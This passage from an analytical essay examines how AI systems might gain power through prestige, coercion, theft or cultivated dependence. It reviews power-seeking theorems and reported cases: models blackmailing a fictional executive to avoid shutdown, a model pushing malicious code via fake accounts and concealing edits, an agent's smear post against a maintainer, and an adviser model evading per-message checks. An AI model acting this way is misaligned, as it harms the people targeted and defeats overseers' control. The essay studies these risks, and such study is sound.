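A commenter called tailcalled thought Wentworth had this backwards. In tailcalled's view, force would stay important however intelligent the agents became, because defence, law and taxes depend on it, while plentiful intelligence would make Jesty's kind of insight less scarce. Wentworth answered that norms and reputation can often replace force. Even if they could not, a government might use force to protect property and contracts and otherwise leave people to trade, so there would be one layer of dominance with no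 hierarchy beneath it. Tailcalled doubted such a government could survive against rivals who cared more about dominance. Wentworth replied that autocracies fall behind market economies in industry and eventually in military strength.

Wentworth and tailcalled disagree partly because they define "dominance" differently. Wentworth means a ranking in which some submit to others, while tailcalled means the use of credible threats. On the definition used here, tax collection depends on dominance, and so does any contract that people keep only because they fear the courts. Tailcalled is therefore right that trade often depends on force.

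An AI could rely on this force without supplying it. If the law recognised its property, the police would protect what it earned, as they protect a shopkeeper's earnings, and it wouldn't need to threaten anyone. It would have more reason to make its own threats if the law didn't protect it or forbade something it wanted. Even an AI with no craving for dominance, and so no use for shows of submission, might still find an army useful.

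### Why theorems about power do not settle the means

Several researchers have tried to prove that AI would seek power. The best-known theorems reveal almost nothing about how an agent would get that power, so they don't show that AI would use coercion.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a leading example from Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). They imagine an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. In one case, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for ever. The right-hand room allows the most patterns of future movement, and shutdown allows only one. They define the power of a state, roughly, as how well an agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the goals it might have.

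For any set of rewards, they then consider every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, two states on the left at 2 each and two on the right at 1 each. It will shut down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s makes it go right, and swapping the 3 with one of the 2s makes it go left. Turner and colleagues prove that at least as many shuffles favour going right as going left, and at least as many favour going left as shutting down. In this sense, most goals favour keeping options open.

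Thorstad argues that this falls well short of showing that AI would disempower humanity. He separates three claims:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In Carlsmith's terms, he has ambition and a good deal of inhibition.

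Thorstad also doubts that counting shuffled goals reveals much about real agents. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling those preferences would make him a criminal, but that does not mean he came close to being one. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of connected states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there and never leaving. That would mean developers could make AI safe just by telling it about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would see that all of Dreamland's states are much alike, counting states is also a poor guide to how it would respond to shutdown.

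The theorem is also limited as a guide to means, because its agent moves between rooms and never deals with anyone who might agree, refuse or fight back. An AI might get control of a laboratory through years of good work or by threatening the director. If both routes led to the same future options, the theorem would rank them equally. If the options differed, the earned laboratory might well offer more, because the staff would still be willing to help. Thorstad mentions the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's related point that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving an AI with fewer agents to interact with.

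*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the idea that power is useful for most goals. Tarsney proves that when one set of possibilities contains another, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the larger set. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and he also proves that no ranking by power can cover every case.

His proof uses two agents that want different kinds of power. With four possible outcomes, one option lets an agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a half and leaves each of the others at a sixth. An agent that is content with anything except one disaster prefers the first option, which guarantees a good result. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, which gives it a chance of a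 half instead of a third. Agents could divide in a similar way over service and coercion. An AI that was easy to please might get nearly everything it wanted through service, while one with a single extreme aim might gamble on seizing power.

Tarsney expects the usefulness of power to predict an agent's behaviour better when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Most goals would favour seeking such power unless the downsides were very large or the alternative was already very good. In a world of many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky, its usefulness may predict relatively little. This matches the threshold formula, where S, K and L matter most while success is uncertain.

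Tarsney also gives an example in which deference alone provides absolute power. A group of friends is ordering a pizza, and each is so meek that they would accept any toppings another suggested. Each friend can therefore bring about any order without threatening the others or taking power from them. An AI whose users always followed its advice would have power in the same sense. A theorem that predicts power-seeking is therefore compatible with an AI that gains all its power through prestige-like influence.

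Thorstad's criticism of the theorems is stronger than his evidence that AI will have scruples. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise an atrocity when someone described one, but not what it would do while carrying out a long task with a person in its way and no one asking about ethics.

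### Routes that are neither prestige nor dominance

An AI that found coercion too risky could trade with people instead, without having to earn their admiration. A builder can buy timber from a seller who neither respects his judgement nor fears him, and an AI with money could hire people in the same way. Over time, though, a reliable customer may gain prestige, and a very rich one may be able to make threats.

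An AI could also use manipulation to get people's cooperation without frightening them or deserving their trust. Salib and Goldstein describe an early test in which GPT-4 had to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots. When the worker asked why it needed help, the model pretended to be blind. The worker helped willingly, but only because of the lie. They also discuss CICERO, an AI that plays the strategy game Diplomacy better than the average human. It persuaded people to form alliances with it and then broke those alliances.

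An AI could also steal. If it quietly diverted computing power to its own projects, nobody would defer to it or yield to it, because nobody would know. Theft differs from open coercion in one important way, which is that a thief who isn't caught can keep the job. Suppose the theft would add G to the value of continued service, and that an AI whose theft fails loses its position. Theft then pays when

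p > (S + K + L)/(S + G + L),

where p is now the chance of getting away with it. With S at 20, K at 10, L at 0 and G at 80, the threshold is 0.3, the same as for coercion in the first case in the table. But if S rises to 60, the threshold for theft reaches only 0.5, compared with 0.7 for coercion. It always stays below 1 as long as the stolen goods are worth more than the cost of taking them. Making service more rewarding is therefore a weaker defence against theft than against threats, and people would also need to make theft easier to detect.

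Finally, an AI might get what it wanted without dealing with people at all. An early theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which Thorstad (2024) discusses in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes such an agent. Their model divides the universe into regions, and the agent moves resources to the regions it cares about most. It will strip a region it doesn't care about whenever it can use the resources better elsewhere, and a region it cares about slightly if the gain is large enough. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He objects that the designers choose how much the agent cares about each region, and that it would bring resources into the human region if they gave that region enough weight.

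One of Wentworth's commenters imagined more concrete cases, such as an AI that builds factories on the sea floor, in the asteroid belt or deep underground. It neither trades with people nor tries to rule them, and it fights them only if they attack. Tailcalled still saw these as conflicts over dominance. The commenter compared the AI to a person who drives a bulldozer over an anthill without noticing, which hardly seems like a ruler's relationship with subjects.

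Under the definition used here, an AI has dominance only if someone yields to it. If governments leave the sea-floor factories alone because they fear retaliation, the AI has dominance over them. If it destroys people who never had a chance to yield, it has used force without gaining any rank. Current AI is far from being able to operate independently, since it runs on chips and electricity that people supply. But an AI that could maintain its own factories would have much less reason to earn people's goodwill or to threaten them.

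AI may also find routes to power that nobody has thought of. *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) questions the assumption that artificial general intelligences (AGIs) would understand the world as humans do. If they did not, they might have no interest in money, armies or public trust, and might seek kinds of power that people would not recognise. This possibility weakens the case for expecting a familiar kind of takeover, but it would also make it harder to know what to guard.

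## What AI models have done when someone stood in their way

The clearest cases of attempted coercion by AI models come from simulations run in 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic gave models ordinary office work, such as managing email, in an invented company. In some versions, the model learned that someone planned to replace it or limit what it could do on its own. In others, the invented company's strategy conflicted with the model's goal. Either situation alone could lead to blackmail, though nobody had told the models to use it. The Jerusalem Post describes one run in which Claude Opus 4 read emails suggesting that it would be shut down and threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

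This was an attempt at dominance, since the executive's only reason to give in would have been to avoid exposure. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced Anthropic's chart of how often five models did this in 100 runs each:

| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
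| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

In a harsher version, a model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and most models did. Anthropic called that set-up "extremely contrived" (Fortune, 2025).

The blackmail scenarios were contrived too. Anthropic wrote, in a passage Willison quotes, that it had deliberately given the models "no other way to achieve their goals". Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail over failure 96% of the time, but we can't tell from this how often it would choose dominance over prestige if it could also succeed by making a good case for itself.

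Critics also suspected that the wording of the instructions caused the behaviour. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Wyatt Walls, who pointed to a test suggesting that the self-preservation came from a single line about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. Mowshowitz doubts that models behave this way only when someone sets them up to, and expects people to routinely set them up like this. That answers the critics well on risk, but if one sentence can produce most of the behaviour, the behaviour is poor evidence of a settled preference for threats.

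### Invented supporters

More recent evidence involves a real person. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several of them a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It gave them internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

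In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge inside the test network and turned to an unrelated public software project. It submitted malicious code to the project, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes go in. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, also quotes its complaint, "I don't think your warning is fair". The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

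Under the definitions used here, the fake accounts were manipulation that imitated prestige. AISI describes them as a way of pressuring the maintainer, but nothing it describes amounts to a threat. Like the copy counts in Morgan's dot-counting experiment, the invented supporters made it look as if other people had reviewed the code and thought well of it. The attempt failed because the maintainer could read the code, much as the players in Brand's quiz ignored popularity when they could see the scores.

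The agent also lacked a good legitimate option in this case. Constantin reports Anthropic's finding that the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, which made the challenge very hard or even impossible to solve within the rules. AISI accepts that this contributed, but adds that in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. The mistake therefore can't fully explain the agent's behavior.

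### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped it. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet access was real. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

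With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. A further section telling it not to attack had a much larger effect, though it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Of the six other models in this experiment, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

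The reasons Mythos 5 gave were often bad. For example, it found a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task, but say this is difficult to establish.

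If they are right, Mythos 5 had no particular desire to coerce people, as one would expect of a system that treats people as means or obstacles. The result also exposes a weakness in relying on inhibition. A model strongly averse to harming real people may still harm them if it too readily decides that they are not real.

### Why newer models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios and tested eight models in them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main kind of reason it gave when it did not go through with an attack.

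| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
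| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

These are not rates of pressuring people. Trying to influence a human reviewer was a separate stage, and models sometimes skipped it.

The reasons in the last column may matter as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be impractical. In terms of the threshold for coercion described earlier, its estimate of success was low, so it might attack if the attack were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave reasons that would still apply if the attack were easy.

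Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, and Constantin reports that Anthropic saw the same trend in its own replays. But the newer models also suspected more often that their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute it to better alignment. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is similarly hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs the model stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting back were fabricated.

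GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered an attack in the new scenarios, but both often continued one in the replays, which started from Mythos 5's summary with the attack already prepared. Perhaps models are more willing to continue a plan than to start one. If so, a model that would not choose coercion itself might still carry it out after taking over another agent's work.

### A public attack on a maintainer

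Five months before the AISI incident, an AI agent had a dispute with another software maintainer. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a popular charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, closed the submission, and the agent responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). According to heise's *WTF*, the agent complained that its 36% speed improvement was unwelcome while his 25% was fine, and demanded, "Judge the code, not the programmer." A day later it published a second post offering a truce.

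In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the first post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The post combined two ways of seeking rank, prestige and dominance. The agent used speed figures to claim prestige, as a reason for readers to defer to it as the better programmer. The personal attack was closer to dominance, but it was an odd form because the agent did the damage first, which gave Shambaugh less reason to yield. Such retaliation would work better on the next maintainer, who could see what happens to people who say no.

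Matplotlib would not have accepted this submission on the strength of its code alone, because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and Shambaugh had written up the task for beginners. He had spent longer describing the change than it would have taken him to make it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would have turned it down anyway.

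When Shambaugh wrote his account, nobody knew whether a person had ordered the attack, though the agent's operator later came forward. He thought someone might have ordered it, or the agent might have drifted into it on its own, since it could edit the file that defined its personality. He considered the danger much the same either way, because one person with a hundred such agents could harass thousands of people. But the difference matters a lot to anyone trying to learn what agents prefer, because an agent that attacks someone on request is showing obedience.

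The attack did not get the code accepted, but it won the agent some support. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually when people had followed a link straight to its blog. His count is informal, and he was not a neutral observer. Still, it suggests that an agent can persuade a fair number of onlookers even when the person in its way doesn't give in.

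### Deference between models

Models can also give one another status without any threat. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, adapted a classic experiment on human status. Two models separately rated the sentiment of the same film review. Each then received its partner's rating and supposed identity, and could change its own rating. Barkett counted a change towards the partner's rating as deference.

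When both partners were copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, their titles made a large difference. The copy called "junior trainee" deferred in 59% of trials, and the copy introduced as "senior expert and team leader" deferred in 24%. Barkett then paired GPT-4.1 nano with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the stronger model had the senior title, it deferred in 37% of trials and the weaker model in 78%. Giving the weaker model the senior title did not reverse the hierarchy, as both models then deferred about 75% of the time.

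This looks more like prestige than dominance, because neither model could punish the other. But the weaker model may have been quicker to change its answer regardless of its partner. Barkett warns that models might come to seek status, but this experiment measured only how they respond to rank that someone else has assigned. Both models are also old and small, and a film rating gives a model little reason to keep its first answer.

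### Trust as a route to autonomy

An AI that wanted power as a means might do reliable work for months so that people would give it more freedom. Tests for this are much rarer than tests for blackmail or sabotage. Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) come fairly close to such a test in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*. They tested 11 reasoning models on more than 1,000 scenarios covering seven kinds of risk, including influence operations. Some scenarios involve long-term planning and can show whether a model gathers resources or tries to shape the systems that will replace it. The tests detected risky behaviour at rates from about 14% to 73%, depending on the model, but these rates cover everything from deception to cheating on a task, so they don't show how often models build trust strategically.

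A model that patiently earns influence would be hard to catch. While it is doing good work in order to gain autonomy, it looks the same as a model that just does good work, whereas blackmail is obvious in a transcript. Published cases are therefore likely to overrepresent coercion, even if models more often earn influence patiently.

### What the cases show about preference

These cases show that current models can resort to threats, deception and public attacks when a person is in the way, sometimes without anyone suggesting it. They are much weaker evidence that models prefer those methods. Anthropic deliberately removed the alternatives, AISI accidentally weakened them, and matplotlib's rules made them unavailable to an agent working alone. When a system can gain so little by behaving well, it doesn't take much to push it to coercion, even if it would rather persuade people.

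Models may also be copying people. They learn from human writing, which includes many stories about blackmail, and an inbox containing both a shutdown notice and evidence of an affair resembles the start of a thriller. A model could continue that story in the usual way without considering how to keep its power. Barkett makes a similar point about status, since human text is also full of hierarchies. A threat produced by imitation could still harm the executive who received it. But its likelihood would depend on how closely the situation resembled a familiar plot, so how often a model makes threats in one dramatic scenario would be a poor guide to what it does in a routine budget dispute.

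### A fair test

A fair test would give a model two workable routes to the same end. For example, a model running a long research project in a simulated laboratory might need more computing power, which a manager controls. It could make an honest case based on its results so far, or it could threaten to hold back work that the manager needs by Friday. Both routes should take about the same effort and carry the same possible reward and loss, and the model should be able to learn from past requests how often each one works.

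The experimenters would first set the two chances of success equal, then vary them. Let q be the chance that persuasion works and p the chance that pressure works. Either route is worth V if it succeeds and costs L if it fails, and K is the model's aversion to using pressure. A model that weighs these values will choose pressure when

pV − (1 − p)L − K > qV − (1 − q)L,

which simplifies to

p > q + K/(V + L).

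If persuasion works half the time, a model that does not care which method it uses will switch to pressure once p, the chance that pressure works, rises above 0.5. If V + L is 100 and a model switches only at 0.7, its aversion to pressure is 20. If it never switches, even when pressure is certain to work, it has either a firm rule against pressure or an aversion of at least 50. A model that chooses pressure when p is below 0.5 prefers pressure for its own sake, which an AI that wanted power purely as a means should not do.

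The model also needs to be free to do something else, such as accept a refusal, ask another person or lie about its results. The experimenters should record lies as manipulation even when the model presents them as an honest case. They could follow Kumarage and colleagues, whose prompts never mention a test and let the model decide what to do instead of listing options. Some models would still guess that they were being tested, so the experimenters should check the model's reasoning for suspicion and ask about it afterwards, as AISI did.

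Researchers could test whether a model is imitating a story or calculating payoffs by keeping the payoffs the same and changing the story. One version might include a scandal and a villainous manager, and another only a dispute over a timetable. If a model uses pressure in the first but not the second, it is probably imitating the story. Researchers would also need many runs, because with 100 the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about 10 percentage points either way, which could hide a modest preference. With 400 runs, the margin would fall to about 5 points.

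The same laboratory could test whether a model builds trust as a means of gaining autonomy. In one version of the test, reliable work would earn the model more autonomy later, while in the other its autonomy would stay fixed whatever it did. If the model worked reliably only in the first version, its good conduct would be at least partly instrumental. The experimenters could then watch what it did with the autonomy it had earned.

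## A model of how advice builds dependence

An AI that can only talk can still gain from being trusted, because it affects the world whenever someone follows its advice. Some AI safety researchers have hoped to make powerful systems safe by "boxing" them, which means letting them answer questions but giving them no other way to act. The person asking remains free to ignore the answers. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) uses a mathematical model of such an adviser to examine whether the person keeps that freedom over a long relationship.

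His results are theorems and worked examples about an imaginary adviser. He did not measure real users or chatbots, and he chose the numbers in his examples to illustrate the theorems. He does not discuss prestige, but his adviser wants influence only as a means to approval.

### How influence grows

The model starts with what Oberman calls the influence coefficient, ε, which is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It runs from 0, where the person ignores the adviser, to 1, where the person does whatever it recommends and the adviser might as well be acting directly. In his example, a driver asks an assistant for directions and stops checking them because they are usually right. A year later, the driver can't work out the route alone. The driver still has the same goals but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

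After each message, influence changes according to

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here δ is the share of existing influence that fades each round, and η is how strongly the message builds reliance. The last term, 1 − ε, is the share of behaviour that does not yet follow the advice, so growth slows as influence rises. Suppose η is 0.01 and influence doesn't fade. The first message raises influence from 0 to 0.01, but the same message adds only 0.005 once influence has reached 0.5. If influence also fades by 1% a round, it levels off at 0.5.

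### Answering or cultivating

In each round the adviser can either answer or cultivate. An answer is as helpful as possible and adds nothing to reliance. A cultivating message is engaging or flattering and builds reliance, but it is slightly less useful. The user then gives the adviser approval worth

q + αε.

The first part, q, is approval for the content of the message. A cultivating message earns c less of this approval than an answer does. The second part is approval that comes from relying on the adviser. Oberman reasons that someone who already defers to the adviser second-guesses it less and so rates the same answer higher.

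Cultivating therefore costs the adviser c now and earns it a little more in every later round. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the adviser's patience, γ. An adviser with a γ of 0.95 values approval in the next round at 95% of approval now, and approval in the round after that at about 90%. Oberman proves that the adviser does best by never cultivating if γ is no higher than

γ* = c/(αη + c(1 − δ)).

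In his main example, α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01 and δ is 0, which puts the threshold for γ at about 0.909. The adviser loses 0.1 by sending the first cultivating message, which adds 0.01 to the approval in every later round. Those later gains are worth 0.09 in total to an adviser with a γ of 0.9, which is less than the 0.1 it loses, and 0.19 to one with a γ of 0.95.

If influence does not fade, even a patient adviser eventually stops cultivating, because each message adds less than the one before. It stops once ε reaches

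1 − c(1 − γ)/(αηγ).

The table applies Oberman's formulas to an adviser that starts with no influence.

| Patience (γ) | Cultivating messages before it stops | Influence when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 64 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 229 | 0.90 |

The adviser cultivates the person only at the start, because influence gained early benefits it for longer. Oberman compares this to a firm that charges low prices to win customers who will later find it costly to switch. After the 64th message, an adviser with a γ of 0.95 gives only its most helpful answers. Someone who began observing it then would see no flattery, although the person it advises already follows nearly half of its recommendations.

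Under the definitions used here, cultivating is closer to manipulation than to prestige. The boiler repairer's neighbours rely on her because her repairs work, but in Oberman's model good answers never build reliance. He deliberately left out the quality of advice because he wanted guarantees that hold however good or bad the advice is. Real users presumably rely more on advice that turns out well. If the most helpful answers also built reliance, the adviser could gain influence without sacrifice, patience or a plan. The model may therefore understate how easily a useful system gains influence.

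### Why a check on single answers misses the effect

A tester might try to certify an adviser at launch by measuring how much one message can change what a person does. If the person starts with no reliance on the adviser, a message can't change their behaviour. Later, a message can change it by at most the current value of ε, so the adviser will always pass a test that allows each message that much influence, even as ε rises.

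A cultivating message need not change the person's behaviour when it arrives. Suppose a user has decided to accept a job offer, and the adviser praises the decision and suggests talking over the next one too. The user still accepts the offer, but she is a little more likely to follow the advice next time. Oberman proves that no limit on ε set at launch can rule out an almost total loss of control unless it also accounts for how patient the adviser is.

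His theorem does not rule out a different kind of test, one that measures how each message affects later reliance. In the main example, a message adds at most one percentage point, which a small study would probably miss. A company with millions of users could detect it by giving different groups different styles of answer and following them for months.

### Caps and resets

Oberman also analyses two safeguards that apply to the whole relationship. A cap holds ε below a fixed level, whatever happens in the conversation. A reset returns ε to a starting level after a set number of rounds.

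The cap limits how much control a person can lose. Oberman measures a person's power by what they can secure in the worst case, whatever the adviser says. This measure draws on the idea of freedom as non-domination (not being subject to another's unchecked power, even when that power goes unused). In his example, a person chooses each round between a hard task they value at 1 and an easy one they value at 0. Alone, they would always do the hard task. If the adviser pushes the easy one, they can count on only 1 − ε, where ε is the cap, so a cap of 0.1 guarantees them 0.9 per round.

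The guarantee is much weaker when one bad choice can spoil later ones. Oberman's general bound for that case is uninformative unless the cap is below 1 − γ, which is 0.05 when γ is 0.95. A cap also leaves the adviser with a reason to cultivate dependence up to the limit.

A reset removes the adviser's reason to cultivate if it comes soon enough. With a γ of 0.95 and a reset to zero, the first cultivating message in a 15-round session loses the adviser 0.1 and later gains it about 0.097, so the adviser never cultivates. In a 16-round session the later gain is about 0.102, so it does.

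Influence barely changes at that point. In a 16-round session, the adviser's best plan is to cultivate once, which raises influence to 0.01. In a 50-round session, it would cultivate for the first 27 rounds and reach about 0.24. A company that set its sessions slightly too long would lose little of the protection, at least if the rest of the model were right.

A more serious problem is that wiping a chatbot's memory does not erase the user's trust, since the user can still remember that it gave good advice last week. Oberman allows for this by letting the reset return ε to a level above zero. He notes that a trusting user may then remain heavily influenced throughout, and that an adviser could build strong rapport within a single session.

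Companies have mostly moved away from resets. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* (Grush, 2026) describes how chatbots now keep context from earlier conversations and use it to tailor later ones. Memory seems to encourage sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models and found more sycophancy with memory systems than with ordinary chat history. In *PersistBench* (2026), switching off long-term memory substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models tested, though the average failure rate was still about 30%.

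These experiments are consistent with Oberman's concern about memory, but they don't test his explanation. A model that remembers a user's opinions can agree with them more easily, even if it has no interest in whether the user relies on it later.

Neither safeguard repairs harm that has already happened. Suppose an adviser keeps recommending an investment that would permanently wipe out a person's savings. If a cap holds the adviser's influence at 0.05, the person has a 5% chance of following the recommendation each round. The chance that the person still has the savings falls below half after 14 rounds and below 1% after 100. Resets would not protect the savings either, because the adviser could rebuild some influence in each session, creating another chance of losing them.

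### Credit for a helpful adviser

Oberman measures a person's total loss as the harm already done plus the control the person can no longer count on, minus a credit if the adviser treats the person better than the worst case.

Suppose ε is 0.47 and the adviser always recommends the hard task that the person values. The person can be sure of only 0.53 per round but actually gets 1, the same as they would get alone. The credit is 0.47, which brings the total loss to zero. But "Kindness does not restore the guarantee", Oberman writes, because the person could not resist if the adviser stopped being kind.

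The credit also shows that Oberman's main example reveals little about harm. The adviser's answers and cultivating messages both push the person towards the easy task, but only because Oberman set them up that way. The adviser would earn just as much approval by recommending the hard task in its answers. Its reward gives it a reason to gain influence but no reason to use that influence against the person. Whether it would do so depends on its other goals, which the example leaves out.

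### What the adviser's incentive depends on

The adviser has a reason to cultivate only if approval rises with reliance. Oberman assumes this link instead of measuring it, and his example makes it strong by setting α to 1, so that complete reliance adds as much approval as the content of the best possible answer does. If α were 0.5, the patience threshold would rise to about 0.952, and an adviser with a γ of 0.95 would never cultivate. If α were zero, no adviser would cultivate, however patient.

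Whether cultivating pays depends just as much on how quickly influence fades. The main example has no fading, but if a tenth of the adviser's influence faded each round, the threshold would rise to 1 and cultivating would never pay. Slower fading can instead make it best to cultivate for ever. Oberman calculated that this happens when η is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and γ is 0.9, with influence held at about two thirds. He computed this kind of case for only four sets of values and did not prove a general rule.

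It is also unclear how much weight a real chatbot gives to later rewards. Oberman connects γ with memory and the length of the relationship. Memory lets a system benefit from earlier flattery, but the system has a reason to plan for that only if its training rewarded results beyond the next reply. A model trained only on ratings of separate replies might flatter people a great deal because they like it, without planning for any later benefit.

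Some companies look beyond users' immediate reactions. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. After an update made ChatGPT too agreeable, OpenAI also began improving how it measures long-term usefulness, rather than only whether users liked an answer at the time. Using such measures could reduce flattery if people tire of it. It could also favour advice that cultivates reliance, because a return visit doesn't show whether someone came back because the advice was useful or because they had become reliant on it. OpenAI does not mention training its models on return rates.

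*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards that Pinterest designed to increase long-term engagement and retention, and has deployed in its recommendation system. Choosing pictures is very different from giving advice, but Pinterest's experience shows that a company can make software optimize for long-term results when it has a commercial reason to.

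### Users who reason from the advice

Oberman's user either follows the advice or does what they would have done without it, but real people have other options. For example, a driver who hears an unexpected instruction may guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that someone who can reason from the messages this way keeps at least as much guaranteed power as his simpler user, so his results may overstate the loss. The advantage disappears when ε reaches 1, because the person then never acts on their own plan.

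But reasoning does not always protect people. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated users who updated their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Each user began undecided between a true claim and a false one. In every round the user expressed an opinion, and the chatbot replied with one piece of evidence. When it was being sycophantic, it chose whatever would best support that opinion, and made evidence up if necessary.

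Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot was sycophantic in every round, half the users became at least 99% confident of the false claim. Even when it was sycophantic in only a tenth of rounds, this happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Limiting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it, since the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic were also less vulnerable, but not immune.

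These simulated users acquired false beliefs, which is different from following recommendations, and the chatbot had no plan to convince them of anything. But the result makes it hard to dismiss Oberman's model by arguing that sensible users would think about what they read.

Users also learn from experience and from each other. In the model from *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), people use experience to form expectations about the quality of an AI's answers, and they check the answers less when they see others accept them, because not checking comes to feel normal. Harder tasks also increase over-reliance. Similarly, popularity had more influence in the dot-counting experiment when people knew little about skill. Oberman's model treats every relationship separately, so it cannot capture trust that spreads from one user to another.

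### Losing the skill to manage alone

Oberman measures a person's loss against what they could have achieved without the adviser. He keeps that baseline fixed, although people often lose skills they stop using. He acknowledges this omission and points out that neither a cap nor a reset would restore lost skills.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model how a person's skill and reliance on AI change together. Skill, measured from 0 to 1, improves with practice and declines when the person delegates tasks to an AI. The person delegates more when the AI's work turns out better than their own, and less when it turns out worse.

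If a person always delegated the same share of tasks, their skill would settle at a single level, which is about 0.54 for someone who delegates 30% under Huang and Vishnoi's default rate of forgetting. But when people adjust how much they delegate based on the results, they move towards either becoming fully skilled and delegating nothing, or losing their skill and delegating everything. If the AI's skill is 0.5, a person with the same skill who delegates a third of their tasks stays balanced between these extremes. Delegating slightly more would lead them to lose their skill, and delegating slightly less would lead them to full skill.

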